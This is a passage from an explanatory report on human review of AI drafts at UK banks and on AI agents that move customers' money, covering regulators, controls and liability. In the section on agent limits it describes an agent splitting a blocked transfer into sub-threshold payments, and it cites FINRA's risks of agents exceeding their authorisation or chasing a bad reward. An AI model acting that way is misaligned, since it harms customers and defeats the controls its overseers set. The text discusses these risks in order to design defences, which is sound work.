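Green's argument seems strongest against a bank that uses human review to justify accepting a poor model. It is weaker against a bank that has measured which errors its reviewers catch and would use the model on that basis.

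### Officials' doubts in 2026

Some officials also began to question how much human approval can achieve. In May 2026, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives of the Bank of England and the FSB thought retaining overall accountability was more important. On this view, a bank should answer for the whole process, including the choice of model, its limits and its monitoring, and an employee's approval of each output can't replace that accountability.

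Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her 30 June speech *Agents of change* that existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents, and that having a person in the loop for all of their actions was "unlikely to be realistic". She said more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability might be necessary. Seers (2026) described the speech as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that its existing frameworks were sufficient. Breeden was talking about systems that trade or make payments, so having a person check a draft letter may still be useful.

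At three meetings with the Bank of England in late 2025, banks and insurers said that AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several suggested putting more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what systems can do (Bank of England, *Summary of AI roundtables*, 2026). In February 2026, members of the Bank's discussion group on AI debated whether a human in the loop was enough. One thought that errors might become hard to detect as firms used more AI, so firms might have to monitor a system's individual components in real time instead of its outputs (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, February 2026). The June *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) add that firms rely widely on human checks, although these may not be practical everywhere. Members suggested more wargaming, in which a firm simulates what could go wrong and how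 its systems would respond.

These were members' views, not the Bank's policy. Others in finance still defend human checks, and speakers at a Bloomberg event in the autumn stressed the importance of keeping a person in the loop. Bowie (2026) asks how long that will continue in *AI assistants for human overseers?*.

The FSB has not given up on human review, but its June 2026 report tries to prevent rubber-stamping, in which people approve everything without really checking it. It describes several measures:

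- Firms reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions.
- They record when reviewers override the AI, look for patterns and use what they learn to improve both the AI and the review.
- They investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, and cases where frequent overrides suggest that the system itself is at fault.
- They give the job of monitoring a system to people who did not design or develop it.

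The FSB presents these as sound practices but gives no figures for how many more errors reviewers catch as a result. They are sensible, but some are hard to carry out. To reward the quality of reviewers' decisions, for example, a bank has to know which decisions were right, so someone has to check the work again.

The industry's main concern is that supervisors will demand human review everywhere. In its reply to the FSB, the trade body GFMA (2026) asked for wording that could not be read as requiring human oversight in every case. It argued that for low-risk uses and internal productivity tools, automated controls, alerts, comparison with other models and independent testing may work and be easier to sustain than manual steps that add no value, and that firms would remain accountable.

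The £800 cost of catching each error suggests that GFMA has a point about low-risk uses. But its members would save money by dropping the reviews, so they should have to show that a manual step adds no value before they remove it. Automated checks also have weaknesses, since a second model can make the same errors as the first. The FCA tested language models for explaining financial matters to consumers and concluded in May 2025 that checking their output takes both human judgement and automated tools, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025).

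### Planting errors

A bank can find out what its reviewers miss by planting errors. Software inserts drafts with known mistakes among the real ones, records whether the reviewer notices the mistakes, and shows the reviewer the answer immediately afterwards. It also has to stop the planted drafts from being sent.

Airports already do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real passengers' bags and telling screeners at once whether they caught them. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with many targets and full feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. Planting errors can therefore improve attention as well as measure it. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test with bank employees reading AI drafts.

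Suppose the bank with the new model plants 200 errors among its 10,000 drafts, and reviewers catch 60 of them. They are catching about 30%, with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. They also catch six real errors, so the bank can estimate the total number of real errors as

6 / 0.30 = 20

and conclude that about 14 got through. An estimate based on six errors is very rough, but it is far better than knowing only that reviewers made six corrections. It also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. A planted fee of £500 a day would flatter the reviewers, so the bank should copy mistakes that its model has actually made, including omissions.

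Reading 200 extra drafts takes a little over three hours. If the exercise brought the share of errors caught back up to 60%, reviewers would find 12 real errors instead of six, and each extra error would take far less time to find than those in the original review. But reviewers might become so suspicious that they start "correcting" good drafts.

### Links to the source

In a 2025 experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 308 people answered questions with the help of a language model's answers, some of which were wrong. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on the wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when an explanation contradicted itself.

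The difference is probably that a source gives the reader something to check, whereas an explanation is more text from the same model. In another experiment, described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's bad recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

For a bank, this is a reason to put the relevant line of the price list beside each fee in a draft, so that the reviewer can compare the two quickly. Links to sources still don't show what the draft has left out. To catch omissions, the reviewer could list the main facts in the file before seeing the draft. In a 2022 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who recorded their own opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether the AI was right or wrong. The method makes people more independent but not necessarily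 more accurate, and it takes up much of the time that the draft was supposed to save.

### Tracking overrides and time

Override tracking is cheap because the software already knows what reviewers change. It works best when errors are common. If 2% of drafts are wrong, the chance that 500 drafts contain no errors at all is

0.98⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

so a reviewer who approves 500 in a row without a change has almost certainly missed something. If only 0.2% are wrong, the chance is about 37%, and an unbroken run of approvals proves nothing. Override tracking thus loses most of its power as models improve. A bank also shouldn't set a target for overrides, because reviewers can meet it by changing commas.

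The time reviewers spend on each draft is often more revealing. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged the claims, and the doctors signed off on the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed this account of its process. No language model was involved, but a bank could use the same measure to find reviewers who approve 300-word letters in five seconds. A slow approval is weaker evidence of careful reading, since the reviewer may have been doing something else.

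### Limiting the workload

Giving people more time can help them catch errors, particularly in cases where the AI has low confidence. In experiments published in 2022, Rastogi and colleagues gave people extra time for these cases. The extra time, combined with an explanation, made people less likely to stick to the AI's suggestion when it was wrong. EU aviation rules generally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image viewing, but there is little evidence on the right limit for people who read financial text.

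A bank can at least limit how many letters it assigns to each employee, so that they have time to check each one properly. If reading a letter and comparing it with the file takes four minutes, an employee who spends six hours a day on this can check 90 letters. If a manager assigns 300, the employee won't have time to check most of them properly.

Banks should also make it as easy to object to a draft as to approve it. In a 2025 experiment with 2,784 people, Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter found that requiring participants to correct the errors they flagged made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. If approving a draft takes one click but rejecting it means rewriting the letter and filling in a form, reviewers will approve more bad drafts. Banks could let reviewers flag a problem with one click and have a colleague rewrite the letter.

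Most of these remedies come from other fields or small experiments, so a bank should test them on its own employees. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways of showing that oversight meets the AI Act's requirements. With a checklist, a firm confirms, for example, that overseers have a stop button and know about their tendency to trust AI too much, a check the doctors in Pakistan would have passed. With an experiment, the firm measures whether overseers catch problems.

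An experiment need not take much staff time. Suppose 40 employees each check 50 drafts containing five planted errors in total, and half of the employees see the source beside each claim. If that group catches 60 of its 100 errors and the other group catches 40, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, though a few very careful employees in one group could distort the result. At two minutes a draft, the test takes 67 hours, less than half the time the bank's reviewers need to read 10,000 drafts once.

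## What changes when the system acts as well as writes?

An AI agent can make payments through the bank's other software, and a wrong payment takes effect at once, whereas a wrong sentence does harm only if someone relies on it. A bank therefore has to control what the agent can do as well as check what it writes. The agents that British banks have given customers so far do fairly modest things, such as moving money within the customer's own account. The law on agents that do more is unsettled.

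### One request, step by step

Suppose Aisha, a self-employed customer of a British bank, has £18,000 in a savings account that pays 1.1%. In December she types into the bank's app, "Move my savings to a better account."

The software gives the model her message and a list of tools, which are programs the model can ask it to run. The model predicts text as usual, but some of that text is a request, such as "show the balance of the savings account". The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and has the model continue. The loop ends when the model writes a final message to Aisha. In her case it goes like this:

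1. **Reading data.** The agent fetches her balances and her last three months of payments.
2. **Comparing products.** It looks up the bank's savings accounts. One pays 3.9% and allows withdrawals at any time. Another pays 4.6% but locks the money in for a year.
3. **Choosing.** It takes "better" to mean the higher rate and picks the locked account.
4. **Moving money.** It opens the account, transfers the £18,000 and writes, "Your £18,000 is now in an account that pays 4.6%."

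Every word of that message is true. But Aisha pays a tax bill of about £6,000 at the end of each January, and the last one fell outside the three months that the agent read. The locked account earns her 18,000 × 0.7% = £126 more over the year than the other one. If she has to borrow £6,000 for ten months at an equivalent annual rate of 24.9%, the loan costs

6,000 × (1.249^(10/12) − 1) ≈ £1,221

Suppose an AI agent compares accounts, chooses one, opens it and then writes a message to the customer. A person can review the comparison and the choice like any other draft. From the moment the agent opens the account, a reviewer needs the power to stop or reverse an action. An employee who read only the final message would find nothing wrong with it, and the account would already be open.

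The reviewer also needs to know what the agent read. Given three months of payments, the locked account was a defensible choice, so the mistake is visible only to someone who goes back to the data. Mistakes like this carry forward into everything that follows. If an agent gets each of 12 steps right 98% of the time and never notices its own mistakes, it handles only

0.98¹² ≈ 78%

of requests correctly. A letter with one weak sentence in 12 may still be useful, but a transfer of the wrong amount to the right account isn't.

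Agents can recover from some mistakes. If an agent attempts a transfer larger than the balance, the bank's software rejects it and the agent can try again. This check doesn't stop transfers that are possible but unwise. Retrying can also duplicate a payment if the payment system responds slowly and the agent treats the first attempt as failed. Ordinary software can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference and executing each reference only once.

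The cost of a mistake depends largely on where the money goes. The bank can reverse a transfer between two of Aisha's ordinary accounts in seconds. A payment to someone at another bank usually arrives within seconds, and after that her bank can only ask for the money back.

### How much the customer leaves to the agent

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, describes five roles that a person can have as the AI does more. In Aisha's case they would look like this:

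| Aisha's role | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Operator | Explains an account's terms when she asks |
| Collaborator | Compares accounts with her |
| Consultant | Builds a plan for switching and asks for her preferences |
| Approver | Prepares the transfer and waits for her to authorise it |
| Observer | Moves money within limits she set earlier and keeps a log |

As a consultant, Aisha would probably mention the tax bill, because the agent would ask when she needed the money. As an approver, she would see a transfer of £18,000 to a one-year account and might or might not remember that the tax was due in January. As an observer, she might not learn of the transfer until she tried to pay the tax.

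The case for going further down the table is that people neglect their savings. Mills estimates that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts in the UK. If agents moved all of it to accounts paying two percentage points more, savers would gain £6 billion a year, mostly at the banks' expense. That gives a bank a conflict of interest, since the best account for Aisha may be at a competitor. Her own bank's agent may never look there, while an agent from an outside company may favour whoever pays the company a commission.

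About one in five British adults told the review's researchers they were open to AI making financial decisions for them. Demand was strongest where choices felt complex or mattered most, such as debt advice, pensions and investments. Mistakes in these areas are also the hardest to repair.

### Limits on what an agent can do

The FSB's June 2026 text suggests several controls for agents, especially those that handle customers' funds. It does not set any amounts.

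The bank defines which actions are prohibited and which need a person's approval. For Aisha's agent, it might prohibit taking out a loan and require approval for adding a new payee or locking money away. The approval rule would have given her a chance to stop the transfer.

A bank can require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value. The threshold has to cover running totals as well as single payments. If it is £1,000 and the software blocks an unapproved payment of £18,000, the agent may well make smaller payments instead, and 19 payments of about £950 would transfer the whole sum. This can happen even if nobody designed the agent to evade the rule, because splitting the sum is an obvious way to finish the task.

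The bank can also deny the agent direct access to payment systems. In the FSB's version, the agent prepares a payment and a person executes it. This is realistic for a company's large supplier payments, but not for thousands of small transfers between customers' accounts. It is cheaper to have ordinary software check each request against fixed rules before it reaches the payment system. This is much safer than writing the rules into the model's instructions, because the model can misinterpret an instruction but can't change what the software accepts.

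Finally, the bank records each transaction and the steps before it, including the tools and data the agent used and its stated reasoning for each decision. This record would show that Aisha's agent had read only three months of payments. As with loan refusals, the model's stated reasoning is less reliable than the list of tools.

The FSB also recommends giving each agent its own identifier and only the access its task requires. The bank should watch for an agent that starts reading more customer records than it needs. As agents multiply, the FSB suggests that firms adapt their personnel procedures and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison is useful for access rights, since banks also limit which accounts a new clerk can see, but less useful for discipline, because a bank can't deter an agent with fines or the threat of dismissal.

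FINRA's list of risks, in its December 2025 oversight report, covers much of the same ground from the other side. It warns brokerage firms that agents may:

- act without a person validating or approving the action
- go beyond what the user intended or authorised
- reach results through many steps that are hard to trace
- store, disclose or misuse sensitive data
- lack the specialist knowledge that a task requires
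- pursue a badly chosen reward, to the harm of investors or markets.

The FSB's controls deal fairly directly with the first four but do less about the last two. An agent can stay within every limit, leave a complete record of its actions and still choose badly because it doesn't understand the product. If a firm trains or scores its agent on how much money customers move into the firm's own funds, approval thresholds won't make the agent's recommendations less biased.

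### Which banks have given agents to customers

In December 2025 NatWest, Lloyds and Starling said they were working with the FCA to prepare trials of AI agents with retail customers, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). British banks were ahead of their European competitors in testing agents for customers. JPMorgan and other American banks were using agents for back-office work, and JPMorgan would not comment on plans for customer use.

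Starling Bank went furthest in publicly launching AI that can act for customers. Its *Starling launches UK’s first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026) announced the launch to personal customers on 20 March. A customer can tell the assistant that they need £500 for a trip to Paris in July and ask it to work out the monthly amount and set up automatic transfers. The Next Web's *Starling launches an AI banking assistant that actually does things* (2026) notes that the bank's earlier AI tools only analysed data and answered questions.

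A version for businesses followed in August. Starling Bank's *Starling launches agentic AI assistant for business* (2026) gives the example of an owner who writes, "Put 20% of last month's earnings aside for VAT." The assistant calculates the amount and makes the transfer. If it counts a £5,000 loan from the owner's brother as earnings, it sets aside £1,000 too much.

That mistake would only be a nuisance, because the money goes into a "Space", Starling's name for a separate pot inside the customer's own account. Starling Bank's *How Starling uses AI* explains that customers have to opt in, that the assistant can access their data only while it performs a task, and that it asks for confirmation before certain actions, such as moving money to a Space. Customers can still reach an employee at any hour.

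Starling also promised in August to add a new tool every week for the rest of the year. That would make about 18 new tools by the end of December, and 18 tools can form 153 pairs. Testing each new tool alone is manageable, but an agent can use tools together in ways nobody has tested.

The other British assistants are more cautious, less documented or both:

- NatWest Group planned to give 25,000 customers an assistant built on OpenAI's models by the end of March 2026. It was to answer questions about their recent spending, so despite the label "agentic" it mostly reads and writes. The bank also planned an agent that would let customers report and resolve fraud cases in conversation, where a mistake could matter far more.
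- Lloyds had 7,000 employees test its assistant, which offers spending insights and guidance on savings and can pass customers to human experts (FStech's *Lloyds pilots agentic AI assistant for mobile customers*). It planned a full customer launch during 2026, according to Financial IT's *Lloyds Banking Group Expects Over £100 Million in Value from Next-Generation AI*.
- Revolut (2026) began offering its assistant, AIR, to British customers on 9 April. Revolut's *Getting started with AIR* describes it as an "execution engine" that can, for example, block future payments to a merchant.

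None of the four banks appears to have published how often its assistant makes mistakes, or how often customers reject an action it proposes. The launches therefore show that these banks consider small actions safe enough, but not how reliable the agents are. The τ-Banking results don't show this either, because those tasks were much harder than moving money to a Space.

The FCA has encouraged the trials while warning about them. Jessica Rusu, its chief data officer, told Reuters that agents bring new risks mainly because they can act so fast. She said the FCA would apply the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime, which makes named executives personally responsible for parts of a firm's business.

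On 23 November 2026 the FCA published more detailed expectations on a new web page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that a firm stays responsible for its agent even if a supplier built it. The firm has to understand how much autonomy the agent has and what controls it needs, including under stress. A week later the FCA added, in its examples of good and poor practice, that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O’Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

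### Who bears the loss from a mistaken payment?

If an agent run by Aisha's bank pays the wrong person, the bank will find it hard to blame her, particularly if she never saw the payment. Blame is harder to assign when the agent belongs to an outside company and she has connected it to her account.

Suppose she tells such an agent to pay her landlord £900 and it sends £9,000 to a stranger. In the UK, a payment counts as authorised only if the customer consented to it, in whatever form the customer and the bank agreed. Aisha consented to the agent acting for her but not to this payment. The two readings have very different results:

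| | Aisha's bank | Aisha |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | Refunds £9,000 by the end of the next business day | Loses £35 at most, unless she was fraudulent or grossly negligent |
| Authorised | Owes nothing, but should help to trace the money | Loses £9,000 unless the stranger or the agent's supplier pays |

A bank's record of a valid login is not sufficient proof under British law that the customer consented to a payment. But a bank may argue that a customer who hands over control of an account has agreed to what follows. Starling Bank (2025) already applies this reasoning to third-party providers, which are companies that a customer allows to make payments from the account. Its terms treat their instructions as the customer's own and make the customer responsible for the payments. Such a term can't remove a consumer's legal right to a refund for an unauthorised payment, so the dispute still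 depends on what "unauthorised" means.

American law has a closer precedent, which is bad for the customer. Under Regulation E, if you give someone your card and PIN and they take more than you agreed, the transfers count as authorised until you tell the bank that this person may no longer use the account. An agent with Aisha's login seems similar to that person. But the regulation defines a "person" as an individual or an organisation, so it's unclear whether the rule covers software or the company that supplies it.

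The rules on fraud leave another gap. British banks generally have to reimburse customers up to £85,000 if they are tricked into sending money to a criminal. If the criminal deceives only the agent, for example with a fake invoice that Aisha never sees, it's uncertain whether she counts as having been tricked.

Mills concludes that existing payment rules assume human approval and don't fit payments by agents. The review recommends that the FCA work on a protocol that would let an agent prove whom it acts for and what that person has allowed. In October the FCA said it planned a framework on the identity of agents, delegated authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS, *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). UK Finance, the banks' trade body, has called for clearer rules on digital verification because agents raise new questions about authorisation and liability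 (Liang, *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification*, 2026).

For now, the FCA expects each bank to work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the agent may do and how the customer gets help if something goes wrong. It also asks banks to consider whether to accept payments from agents at all, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. A cautious bank could refuse these payments, but it couldn't enforce the refusal if it can't distinguish an agent using the customer's login from the customer.

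### Is the agent's choice regulated advice?

UK rules on personal recommendations probably don't apply to a plain savings account, because they cover investments such as shares and funds, not cash deposits. The Consumer Duty still applies to Aisha's bank, which would have trouble explaining why its agent locked away her tax money.

If an agent decides that a "better account" for a customer is a stocks and shares Isa, recommending one based on her finances is very likely regulated advice. If it also buys the investments without asking her, it may be managing them at its own discretion, which is a separate regulated activity. Ranil Boteju of Lloyds has suggested that savings could one day go automatically into tax-free Isas if customers agree beforehand. That would be a convenience with a cash Isa, but an investment Isa would need much more permission and a proper look at the customer's circumstances.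 American law draws a similar line, since a bank deposit generally isn't a security but a share in a money market fund is.

One vague request can lead to a regulated or an unregulated service, depending on which product the agent picks. A bank can deal with this by limiting the agent to a list of cash accounts. The problem is bigger for an outside company with a general-purpose agent. According to Albu, the FCA says that a company isn't exempt from authorisation because it calls itself a technology provider, and that payment services, credit broking and financial advice may all require authorisation. Mills found that about 26% of people trust general tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and that few realise they would have no formal route to redress. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the FCA to review the boundary of regulation within three to six months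 of the July report.

### What supervisors asked in October 2026

Supervisors' questions go beyond customers' payments. Anand and colleagues reported on 13 October that three leading American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks about advanced AI. They wanted to know whether banks:

- use technology developed in China
- use AI agents in their defences against cyberattacks
- can control increasingly autonomous systems.

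In Europe, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans in case AI caused serious disruption sooner than they expected. The report relies on unnamed sources, so the exact wording of the questions isn't public. Supervisors can sensibly ask whether a bank can control its agents, but a "yes" means little without evidence. They would learn more by asking when the bank last switched an agent off and how long employees took to do its work by hand.

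American banks have little federal guidance on AI systems that act, because the 2026 guidance on model risk excludes agents. State attorneys general object to this. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that they issued the warning in September and want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. A later administration would also find a statute harder to withdraw than guidance.

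### Approving each action or setting limits in advance

One big advantage of having the customer approve each action is that Aisha knows about her tax bill and a bank employee probably doesn't. But the approval screen has to remind her of it. "You won't be able to withdraw this money until December 2027. Continue?" is a much better question than "Transfer £18,000 to One-Year Saver?"

The disadvantage of asking customers to confirm each transfer is that they stop reading the requests. If an agent makes 20 transfers a month and one in 200 is wrong, the customer is asked to approve a wrong one about every ten months, after confirming about 200 correct ones. The research on inattentive reviewers gives little reason to think the customer will notice the error.

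Limits set in advance don't depend on attention in the same way, because they restrict the damage even if nobody is looking. The most a customer can lose is roughly

daily limit × days until someone notices

If a system can transfer up to £200 a day and the customer checks the account once a week, it could transfer £1,400 before the customer notices a mistake. If the bank sends a notification after every transfer and the customer reacts within a day, the most it could transfer is £200. The UK has had a similar arrangement since 2022, when its largest banks had to start letting customers give a company a single authorisation to make repeated transfers between their own accounts, up to an amount the customer sets.

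But a limit on amounts wouldn't have protected Aisha, since anyone who wants to move £18,000 has to set the limit high enough to allow it. Her loss came from the lock. Limits can also go out of date. Mills doubts that a single consent is enough for an agent that acts continuously. Someone who set generous limits while working may forget to lower them after losing the job, so an expiry date would help.

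It makes sense to require approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as paying a new payee, borrowing or locking money away, and to use limits for the rest. That might leave the customer with two approvals a month instead of 20. For large transfers, the bank could also announce the action and wait a day before carrying it out. A day's wait would cost Aisha about £1.38, the difference between 1.1% and 3.9% interest on £18,000. Mills recommends similar caution for the FCA itself, with its own AI preparing actions for supervisors to approve but not acting unobserved.

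Neither approach to a single customer's account deals with many agents doing the same thing. Suchitra Nair of Deloitte told Reuters that agents could react to identical market signals and move deposits quickly enough to make bank runs more likely and faster. If 100,000 customers' agents each moved £18,000 out of one bank on the same afternoon, it would lose £1.8 billion, and every transfer could be within the customer's limits. Individual approval would slow this down, partly because customers would respond at different times. If customers stop approving transfers one by one, banks and supervisors will need another way to slow withdrawals.
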